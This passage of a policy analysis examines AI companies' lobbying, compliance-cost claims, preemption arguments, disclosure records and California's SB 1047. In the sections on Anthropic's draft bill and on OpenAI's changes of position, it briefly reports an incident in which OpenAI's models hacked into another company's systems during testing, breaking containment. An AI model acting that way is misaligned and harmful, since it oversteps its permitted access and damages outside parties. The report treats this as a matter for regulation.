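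*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats a much higher estimate from 2021, that complying with the EU's AI Act could make up as much as 17% of an AI system's total cost. The estimate's relevance to frontier models is doubtful, because fixed costs are a larger share of the total for cheaper products. A €400,000 compliance bill would be 17% of the cost of a €2.4 million system, but less than 0.1% of the €457 million that The Future Society estimated for GPT-4. Frontier models have also become more expensive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives estimates, partly from a consultancy, of hundreds of millions of dollars for a 2026 training programme and $1 billion to $3 billion for a model in late 2027.

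These estimates mostly cover staff time and outside evaluators. Securing and monitoring a model during training costs far more. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used meaningful amounts of computing power, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Cost is therefore a weak argument against requiring developers to publish risk plans, but a much stronger one against rules on how they train models.

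Some of the largest cost claims are about AI laws other than safety rules. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that Colorado's AI Act would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. That law dealt with discrimination by AI systems across the economy, so the projection is of little use for estimating the cost of a safety audit at OpenAI.

### The $600 billion claim for preemption

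The most quoted figure comes from CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would bring the federal government $561 billion in extra tax revenue and save it $39 billion on contracts by 2035.

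Wagener based the tax figure on a forecast from Penn Wharton, a budget research group, that AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035. He credited the entire gain to preemption. In his table, the economy without preemption follows the official baseline exactly, which implies that state laws would cancel all of AI's gains. In the text, he makes the weaker claim that state laws would slow adoption and delay most of the benefits beyond the ten-year window. If state laws prevented a tenth of AI's gains, the same method would give a tax figure of $56 billion.

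To estimate the savings on contracts, Wagener assumed that uniform rules would raise AI use among professional-services contractors by 20%. He multiplied this by a 15% productivity gain to get 3% and applied that to $1.3 trillion of spending.

Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the total at up to $269 billion. The tax part more than doubled between the two versions because Wagener switched to a different forecast of AI's benefits. Neither version measures what any state law costs or separates frontier safety laws from the hundreds of other AI bills that preemption might block.

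### Which companies have most to lose

A closed-model developer keeps its model's weights on its own servers and sells access to the model. An open-weight developer publishes the weights, and then cannot recall them or monitor how people use them. The basic incentive affects the two kinds of developer differently, and affects their investors and suppliers in other ways.

| Kind of company | What safety rules threaten | Position its interest predicts |
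|---|---|---|
| Closed-model developer | Release dates and trade secrets | Accepts duties it already meets; fights liability and powers to block a model |
| Open-weight developer | Its ability to publish at all | Opposes duties that cover what other people do with a model |
| Start-up | Little, if it falls below the thresholds | Indifferent, unless the thresholds might fall |
| Venture investor | The few start-ups that grow past the thresholds | Opposes even rules that exempt small companies |
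| Chip maker | Sales, if rules slow or cap training | Ignores audits; fights pauses and export limits |

Chip makers and venture investors fit the predictions well. Nvidia has mainly fought export limits, and Andreessen Horowitz backs light federal rules even though the main frontier bills exempt most start-ups. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also signed the voluntary White House accord. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, an opponent of Huang, suggested he would keep resisting "meaningful regulations", though this is her description of his views.

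Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter monitoring rules in California would push costs onto "smaller upstarts" if lawmakers eventually extended them to more companies. His warning is more credible because his company specialises in AI control systems and might well gain from such rules. He added that the protections might be necessary anyway.

Closed-model developers do not all take the same position on regulation. Illinois passed SB 315, which requires yearly outside audits of the leading developers, despite opposition from a "fierce tech lobby" that did not include Anthropic or OpenAI, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Companies with similar products and exposure to the law took different sides, so their positions must depend on more than the type of business.

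Open weights are even harder for the theory to explain. OpenAI signed an open letter in 2026 in defence of open weights, although the theory implies that a closed-model developer should welcome rules that burden competitors who give their models away. Lehane also wrote that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". OpenAI has published some open-weight models itself, which may partly explain its position. Anthropic did not sign the letter, but said that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, as Willison (2026) reports.

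### Why a company might ask for rules

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known account of why some companies ask for regulation. Baptists campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought it was wrong. Bootleggers benefited from the same laws because the legal shops closed and their customers could buy only from bootleggers. The two groups didn't need to meet or like each other for the laws to suit them both.

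In AI, the R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance to regulation, casts safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading developers as the bootleggers, and accepts that many of the advocates are sincere. It argues that the developers face intense competition, with quality-adjusted prices down by about 80% since 2023, and that rules would let them raise their rivals' costs. This could work because much of the cost of complying is fixed, so it weighs more on smaller developers. The Future Society estimates that a developer at 10²⁴ operations would pay about nineteen times as large a share of its investment as one at 10²⁶.

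Even so, that larger share is only 1.34%, and most frontier laws exempt small companies entirely. California's SB 53 imposes its main duties on companies with revenue of at least $500 million. Raising rivals' costs could be the main motive only if the rivals were other large companies or the developers expected the thresholds to fall.

R Street also suggests that some companies seek rules because they expect worse ones if they stay out of the process. That fear was reasonable by the autumn of 2026. The Sanders bill would ban superintelligence, and eight states suing OpenAI had asked a court to stop it from testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to thezvi, a blogger who favours strict rules. Companies may also want a reputation for caution. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell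 shares to the public when OpenAI made its September 2026 appeal.

### The capture charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. He blamed the company for a wave of state bills that he said was hurting start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted smaller companies. He also said that Anthropic preferred a federal standard, and that hurting start-ups would hurt Anthropic because they were among its customers.

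Amodei's point about the exemption answers the claim about start-ups well, but it doesn't rule out an advantage for Anthropic over large competitors. An advantage alone would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, however, and Sacks did not show that Anthropic had moved policy away from the public interest.

A year later Anthropic faced nearly the opposite complaint. In the autumn of 2026 someone gave the press a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Thezvi objected in October that it was weaker on the whole than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the main criticisms:

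- Preemption: The draft would override some state safety laws. Cimino said Anthropic would accept this only in return for a very strong federal standard, and that some members of Congress were reluctant to vote for any bill without it. He promised to make the states' remaining role clearer.
- Blocking a model: The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court, with an independent evaluator's assessment in support. Thezvi wanted the government to be able to halt a model first and argue later, and wrote that Anthropic seemed to be putting its business interests first. Cimino said that such a power needs guarding against abuse.
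- The threshold for catastrophe: The draft copied California's, which thezvi describes as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Thezvi pointed out that the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's models hacked another company in July 2026, fell far short of this. The draft did contain a separate duty to report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems, which would seem to cover that case.

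Unlike earlier proposals, the draft would let a court halt a developer's internal use of a dangerous model, which thezvi welcomed. A desire to raise rivals' costs doesn't explain the draft's weak parts well, because a high threshold and a slow blocking procedure would help Anthropic's rivals as much as Anthropic. Either a wish for lighter rules or a compromise to win votes would explain them.

### OpenAI's changes of position

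In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a federal agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw the licence. In 2024 the company opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

OpenAI (2025) warned California's governor in an August letter that a "patchwork" of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. It also argued that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often could not. Critics now make a similar argument about OpenAI's own proposals. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company lobbied against SB 53 that year. Lehane, however, now lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI has supported.

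OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (3 June 2026) called for a federal framework based on the state laws. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate the most capable models but could not approve or block them. Federal law would also displace state laws on the same risks, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

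In August OpenAI went further, urging California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, along with stronger cybersecurity. On 9 September Lehane called for mandatory national requirements, including notice to victims when a model breaks into their systems during development. He also endorsed four California bills. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* calls the September statement a reversal and reports that OpenAI had previously lobbied against some of the bills. The change was smaller than that suggests, since the June blueprint already included compulsory testing. Lehane did not ask for licences, which OpenAI had supported in 2023.

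### Incidents, staff or preemption?

Lehane attributed OpenAI's endorsement of bills it had not backed before to a "recent jump in capabilities". The Hugging Face break-in fits the timing of the August and September requests, and it fits their content even better, since a duty to notify organisations whose systems a model has entered during testing closely matches what had just happened. Altman said the break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But OpenAI disclosed it seven weeks after the blueprint, so it does not explain the earlier call for mandatory federal testing.

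Pressure from staff is harder to separate from that disclosure, because it came a week later. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, rather than an immediate slowdown.

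Many AI employees hold shares in their companies, so asking for a possible slowdown is some evidence of conviction. It is weaker evidence than resigning, and their own employer wouldn't fall behind if the slowdown bound every company. "Staff pressure" may also be the wrong term, since OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter. OpenAI responded that it hoped to contribute to government-led work on such tools, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Lehane's September statement cited Pachocki's call for "extreme caution" and asked for shared standards on when to slow or stop. The letter, or the people behind it, probably influenced that part of the statement.

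OpenAI wanted preemption before either event. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, points out that the company asked for national rules in place of state ones throughout 2025 and that its president helps fund a super PAC that seeks to override state laws. Supporting state bills is consistent with that goal. Lehane, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, describes a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which states converge on a common framework that leads to a national standard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) interprets the blueprint as a plan to write the state laws into federal law first and then preempt the states.

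Preemption therefore best explains why OpenAI keeps turning to Congress, and the incidents best explain why its requests became stricter after July. The September endorsements are weaker evidence than the August request that OpenAI's views changed, because all four bills had already passed the legislature and the governor signed two of them the same day.

Trahan's November outline of the FRONTIER Act offers a better test of why OpenAI wants federal rules, because its floor preemption would set a federal minimum and let states go further. If OpenAI backs a bill on those terms, overriding the states was probably not its main reason, but it probably was if the company raises new objections.

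## What lobbying records and public comments show

The main public records of companies' efforts to influence federal AI policy are their quarterly lobbying reports and the comments they send when an agency asks for views on a rule. These records are good evidence of who took part but much weaker evidence of which side anyone was on, though critics of the industry often cite them to show opposition.

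### One report, line by line

Anthony Cimino of Anthropic filed the company's lobbying report for January to March on 20 April 2026. The table shows what Anthropic (2026) entered in each main field and what readers cannot tell from the report.

| Field | What Anthropic entered | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Anthropic, filing for itself | What trade associations did on its behalf |
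| Sum | $1,560,000 | How much went on any one issue |
| General issue areas | Computer industry, science and technology, defense | How the effort was split between them |
| Specific issues | Sixteen entries under the first area, some naming a bill | Whether Anthropic was for or against |
| Bodies contacted | House, Senate, White House Office | Which members or officials, and how often |
| Lobbyists | Seven people, three of them new | What each one asked for |

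Filers give a good-faith estimate on the form, rounded to the nearest $10,000. Anthropic repeated the same sixteen entries under science and technology, and most of them under defense, so the general areas add little information.

The field for lobbyists' earlier government jobs is more informative. One of the new lobbyists had been the White House's liaison to the Senate until January 2025. Another had been deputy chief of staff to a member of the House until January 2026, and left that job and became a lobbyist within a single quarter.

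The entry most likely to cover safety bills is "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", which would apply equally to lobbying for or against yearly audits. Anthropic's next report, the *Lobbying Report* (2026) that Cimino signed on 20 July, named more than a dozen bills and added the Commerce and Treasury departments to the bodies contacted. But it described most of the bills with "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence" or a similar phrase, and gave no position on any of them.

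Lobbying filers can state whether they support or oppose a bill. congress.wiki's *2025 fourth_quarter Filing* reproduces a report in which the filer wrote "Lobbied in support of" and then described a bill to restrain large technology companies. A company negotiating over a bill it only partly supports probably wouldn't state its position so clearly. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) warns that a listed topic doesn't show support or opposition, and recommends checking it against the company's public positions.

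### What never reaches the form

Trade associations file lobbying reports separately from their members. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition. The coalition spent $420,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Neither company's own report shows what the coalition asked for or whether the company agreed.

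Lobbying records can also omit paid advice. The lobbying firm Forbes Tate helps TurbineOne, a defence AI company, with its messaging on AI but isn't registered to lobby for it. The fees therefore go undisclosed, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. This arrangement isn't improper, since advising a company on what to tell Congress is different from lobbying Congress on its behalf.

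In-house staff can fall outside the rules too. According to Crowell & Moring, guidance from 2009 let an organisation stop listing an employee who spent less than 20% of his time for that client on lobbying. A chief executive who meets a few senators a year could fall well below that threshold, though a senator might remember his visit better than many visits from the company's registered staff.

Filers seem to have documents for most of what they report. Congress's audit office, the GAO, estimated that 94% of quarterly reports from mid-2024 to mid-2025 had documents to support the sums. Of the lobbyists who reported lobbying the Senate, 84% could document it. The larger problem for anyone studying opposition is the information that the form doesn't require.

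### Counting lobbyists and fees

Tanglis and O'Grady searched House lobbying reports for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centers, and for related terms such as "facial recognition", then counted the people named.

| Year | Lobbyists who reported AI issues | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% |
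| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% |

About 90% of the 2025 lobbyists matched the keyword search because their reports mentioned AI itself. A lobbyist who worked on AI all year counts the same as one who raised it at a single meeting about hospital billing. Tanglis and O'Grady also point out that a keyword search misses some lobbying, because a client may write "energy infrastructure" and mean data centers.

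Many AI lobbyists have several clients. There were 6,110 pairings of a lobbyist with a client in 2025, up from 1,672 in 2022. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 2025 pairings, and unions, universities and advocacy groups for the rest. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Intuit, which makes tax software, came fourth.

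Some of the growth has little to do with safety rules. Tanglis and O'Grady counted 68 lobbyists who mentioned data centers in 2022 and 406 in 2025. Many of them were presumably lobbying about electricity and building permits.

Public Citizen, which wants Congress to regulate AI, asserts in its report that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". The counts don't establish that, because congressional interest in a subject also attracts lobbyists, and the same rise would appear if the bills had drawn them and then failed for other reasons. The high ratio of corporate to other lobbyists is better evidence, since it shows whose arguments a congressional aide is likely to hear most often.

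Washington lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter, according to Bloomberg Government. This total may include money for other issues, because firms don't have to divide their income by issue. If a hospital pays a firm $100,000 to lobby on Medicare and mentions AI once, the whole $100,000 may be counted. Bloomberg Government also searched for broad keywords such as "robotics" and "smart glasses". But the total leaves out companies' own lobbying staff, so it doesn't include Anthropic's $1.56 million report.

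The total also includes spending by groups on opposing sides. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, partly to stop AI companies from weakening copyright. Andreessen Horowitz, which wants light federal rules on AI, paid outside lobbyists about the same amount. The total is therefore a better measure of how much people cared about AI policy than of how much they opposed regulation.

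### Why Anthropic outspends OpenAI

Anthropic spent $100,000 on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2024, according to LegiList. Its spending has since overtaken OpenAI's.

| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $360,000 | $560,000 |
| January–March 2026 | $1.56 million | $1.0 million |
| April–June 2026 | $1.97 million | $1.2 million |
| July–September 2026 | $2.11 million | $1.53 million |

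The second-quarter figures come from Quartz (2026) and the third-quarter figures from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Reports for the last quarter of 2026 are not due until January 2027. Nvidia spent $2.15 million in the third quarter. Its figure is only roughly comparable with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, because it uses a tax-code definition of lobbying and they use the one in the lobbying law. The $7.5 million in Infobae's headline is a watchdog group's total for the three companies, whose own reports add up to $5.79 million.

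Anthropic spends more on lobbying than OpenAI, but its public record suggests it is less opposed to AI regulation. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 while OpenAI was lobbying against it, and in February 2026 Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First, which backs candidates who favour safety rules, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports.

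Anthropic had reason to hire lobbyists whatever it thought of audits. In the first quarter it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over which military uses of its models it would accept, and its lobbying report listed defence procurement and "acceptable use policy". In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took the company's models offline and forced it to negotiate, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

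None of this shows that Anthropic spent its money asking for stricter rules. The draft federal bill it circulated in the autumn would have overridden some state safety laws. Spending totals also don't distinguish between requests for stricter and looser rules, and one lobbyist can ask for a stronger audit and a weaker liability clause in the same meeting.

Larger companies spend even more. Meta reported $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $5.99 million in the second, though it was also lobbying on children's online safety and privacy. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. Alphabet and Meta together had 174 of them.

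Anthropic's $20 million shows that some of the money supports regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told reporters that all of it was on the side of no regulation. In PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes the more careful claim that the lobbying is "as much about deterring regulation" as about winning government support for the industry. Confirming even that would take evidence from outside the filings, such as letters, draft amendments or the recollections of people who were in the room.

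### What experts and reporters notice

Interviews and news reports can reveal influence that disclosure forms do not record. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study of how industry influences AI rules. Fifteen named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials take up and how they understand them. Thirteen named advocacy, which includes ordinary lobbying, and ten named academic capture, meaning influence over the researchers whose work officials rely on.

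As Bachrach and Baratz might have expected, lobbying reports barely cover agenda-setting, the channel that experts mentioned most often. But the fact that 15 out of 17 experts mentioned it doesn't show how often it happens or how well it works. The experts also read the same papers and talk to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 15 independent observations would be.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) draws instead on 100 news articles, from which it identifies 27 mechanisms of industry influence. The list helps investigators know what to look for, but it is a poor guide to how common each mechanism is. Reporters cover lavish dinners and leaked memos more readily than a series of dull meetings about definitions, and they rarely write about lobbying that failed. A news report that a company tried to influence a rule also does not meet Carpenter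 and Moss's standard for capture.

### Who brings evidence to the regulators

Federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone and consider the comments they receive. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that this process encourages "information capture", in which well-resourced companies gain an advantage by submitting more technical material than anyone else can check. If AI companies were doing this, their comments should contain many references.

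Earlier studies disagree about whether comments sway agencies. Some find only weak links between what commenters request and what the final rules contain, but Susan Webb Yackee and her colleagues found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence. In a November 2026 paper, Tran and colleagues review this research and look for signs of information capture in AI policy. They searched the federal government's register for dockets, the files agencies open for proposed rules or requests for information, and kept 40 from ten agencies. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to some government response. The dockets contained 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after the researchers removed those under two pages, copies from mass campaigns and other unsuitable files.

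A language model then extracted the citations, and the researchers checked its work against 101 comments they had annotated by hand. Its accuracy scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.86 out of 1 across the different kinds of citation. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. Finally, they compared commenters statistically, adjusting for comment length, how often each organisation commented and the tendency of some dockets to attract more citations.

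A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table shows how the other groups compared, with businesses set at 1.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Civil society group | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| University | 2.4 | about 8 | 1.2* |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
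| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

An asterisk means the difference from businesses could easily be due to chance. Businesses relied mostly on websites, citing research articles 83% less often.

Businesses did not cite themselves more than others did, although the researchers had also expected this because an earlier study of food companies' submissions on public health had found it. More than half of the 779 organisations cited their own work at least once, and 38 of them produced 55% of all the self-citations. These were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Self-citations made up 40% of the research works that universities cited, compared with 16% for businesses. These figures contradict a remark in the paper's discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research.

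One difference was that when businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. This is based on only 117 business citations, and the researchers suggest it as a topic for further study. Across all commenters, 42% of the research cited was unreviewed at the time, with no reliable difference between groups. Officials who want current AI research therefore have to read a lot of unreviewed work, regardless of who submits it.

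### How far the comment study goes

These results are evidence against the idea that companies flood regulators with technical material, at least through citations in public comments. The evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest, for three reasons.

Comparing comments at equal length leaves out the effect of sheer volume, which was Wagner's concern. Businesses were the largest group in the sample, with 709 comments. A hundred comments with few references might still take more of an official's time than ten thorough ones.

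The researchers also excluded supplementary attachments, such as appended reports, to focus on what commenters cited directly. A company that wanted to overwhelm an agency with data might well put it in those attachments, but only 165 submissions had more than one attachment, so the exclusion probably changes little.

The third reason is that trade associations cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses did, and more than three times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write informally and leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them. If so, a company's comment with few citations and its association's comment with many are part of the same campaign, and the gap between industry and everyone else is smaller than it looks.

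The study can't show whether any citation changed an official's mind, because many of the dockets have not led to a rule. It doesn't record which policy a comment supported, so a business that asked for stricter testing counts the same as one that asked for none. The 40 dockets cover AI policy generally, and perhaps few commenters had frontier safety in mind. The study also doesn't cover private meetings or testimony to Congress, where companies may do better.

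Tran and colleagues go further and contrast businesses' few citations with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking", which they say may be a delaying tactic. It is fair to expect people who demand evidence to provide some. But a company might cite little because its best evidence is unpublished test results, or because its lawyers wrote the comment in a hurry. Citation counts can't distinguish these explanations from a wish to delay.

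According to Tran and colleagues, a 2017 study of comments on US tobacco rules sorted commenters by the side they took and found that opponents relied more than supporters on sources that lacked peer review or had conflicts of interest. Researchers could not sort lobbying reports this way, but comments usually state a position, so a similar study of comments on AI rules should be possible and would provide stronger evidence.

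### Paying for the research

Companies may influence evidence long before anyone cites it. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Tran and colleagues describe a wider body of work that raises the same concern because AI companies pay for academic research, sponsor conferences, and control much of the data and computing power researchers need.

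In the comment study, a professor whose laboratory runs on a company's grant appears as a university commenter. If industry money shapes what universities publish, some of the independent evidence in the table is less independent than it looks, and counting citations would not reveal this.

A sponsor could crudely suppress results it dislikes, but funding more likely changes which questions researchers ask. A department might produce ten good, entirely honest papers on making models more useful and none on how an auditor might catch a developer hiding something. A researcher who depends on a company for access to its models may also avoid a project because she expects it to annoy the company, even if no one has asked her to.

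The effect of company funding on academics is hard to show, although the funding itself is easy to document. Companies choose researchers who already interest them, so a funded professor who opposes audits may have opposed them before being funded. A good test would compare the same researchers' work before and after funding, or compare funded researchers with similar applicants who were turned down. The same test should apply to charities that fund safety research because they think AI is dangerous, since their grantees also know what the funder believes.

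### Safety work as an argument against oversight

Yew and Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can use safety to avoid regulation. In Tran and colleagues' summary, technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour the companies.

Suppose a developer builds a test for whether its model can help someone make a weapon, publishes the results and invites officials to see it. Officials without their own test may adopt this one, and the developer then knows more than anyone else about what it measures and how to pass it. When a legislator proposes an outside audit, the developer can reply that the danger is already under control and that a law would freeze a fast-moving science. The developer can use the test as a reason not to pass the law even if the test is excellent and its staff built it only to prevent harm.

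Unlike lobbying totals, this argument explains how a company could weaken regulation while spending heavily on safety and saying very little against any bill. But someone could stretch it to fit any behaviour. If safety research counts as a way of avoiding regulation, and neglecting safety research counts as recklessness, then nothing a company did would count in its favour.

A company's response to a bill that would make its voluntary practice compulsory is more revealing, but the lobbying form would list the bill whether the company supported or opposed it. A developer that already runs the test would lose the flexibility to change it and risk penalties, but would otherwise have little to lose from a law requiring it. If the developer supports the law, its safety work probably wasn't a substitute for regulation. If it opposes the law while advertising the test, Yew and Judge's explanation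 becomes more likely, although the developer might reasonably object to a badly drafted requirement.

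## State safety bills in California, New York and Illinois

In 2023 OpenAI and other leading developers voluntarily promised the White House that they would test their models for safety. A year later, California's SB 1047 proposed to make testing a legal duty for the largest models. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since passed bills with similar aims but different duties. Comparing the bills helps to show which duties companies fought, and whether they stopped objecting once legislators changed the text. The comparison is imperfect because the models and the federal government also changed between 2024 and 2026.

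### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) for models that did not yet exist. The final text covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of that computing power.

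Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and the developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General.

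The Attorney General could sue for up to 10% of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and up to 30% for a later one. If the computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million.

Thezvi's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* described the required safeguards as mostly having a policy, disclosing it and following it. Many of the duties fit that description, but the bill would also have banned releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, so a developer could have followed its own policy and still broken the law.

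### Who took sides

The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 before the Assembly committee heard it in June 2024. The committee listed 39 supporters, including three advocacy groups that sponsored the bill, a large service workers' union, and many small AI companies and safety research groups. Some supporters, such as Redwood Research, could have gained work from a law requiring testing and audits.

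The 19 outright opponents were mostly trade associations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce. They included CCIA and TechNet, but also the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, which have no obvious stake in frontier models. The Chamber wrote on behalf of a coalition, and these groups may simply have joined it. The number of opponents is therefore weak evidence of how many businesses had studied the bill.

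No frontier developer appeared on either list. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta gave their views in letters instead.

### Did developers risk prison?

Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, organised a letter that about 140 AI start-ups signed, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. The letter warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

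Y Combinator's claim was false, because an officer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would have committed no crime. The bill did carry a criminal penalty at the time, since a senior officer had to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying. But perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath. Wiener (2024) replied on 1 July that "good faith mistakes are not perjury", and that a wrong prediction about a model was not perjury either.

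Andreessen Horowitz made a narrower claim in *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, warning that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new regulator could lead to jail. That was correct if the misrepresentation was deliberate. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) acknowledged that perjury had to be wilful, but argued that officers would still have to swear to judgement calls about uncertain risks, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger. This is a reasonable objection to sworn risk estimates, but it does not show that anyone could be jailed for failing to anticipate misuse.

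Wiener removed the perjury penalty on 15 August, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the amended bill created no new criminal liability, though existing law on filing false documents with a public agency still applied. The final text sent to the governor supports his account, since its enforcement section provides for civil penalties, damages and court orders.

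### Start-ups and open models

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the $100 million threshold would cover start-ups, because several had raised more than that. But the threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, and a start-up also has to pay for staff, data and failed experiments.

The firm had a better point about fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. The bill covered anyone who fine-tuned a large model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, regardless of cost. That much computing would cost about $30 million at the price implied by the main threshold, but prices fall. Starting in 2027, a state agency could also have changed the number of operations. Wiener's August amendments exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning, and no agency could lower that figure.

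The bill placed these duties on whoever trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the threshold. If someone else made smaller changes, the original developer stayed responsible for the modified copy. Andreessen Horowitz was therefore wrong to write that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law.

This was a serious problem for developers that publish their weights. Opponents concentrated on the shutdown requirement, which they called a "kill switch", and in June the committee limited it to models under the developer's control. Developers were still responsible for modified copies. The committee wrote that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee the safety of a model that others had fine-tuned. It cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures that GPT-4 had trained on 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. OpenAI had said that fine-tuning begins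 to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. On those figures, others could start to alter a published model with about one 65-millionth of the amount of text used to train it.

A closed-model developer can refuse suspicious fine-tuning requests, but Meta could not once it had published a model's weights. The duty was therefore more burdensome for Meta than for OpenAI, even though the bill applied it equally to both.

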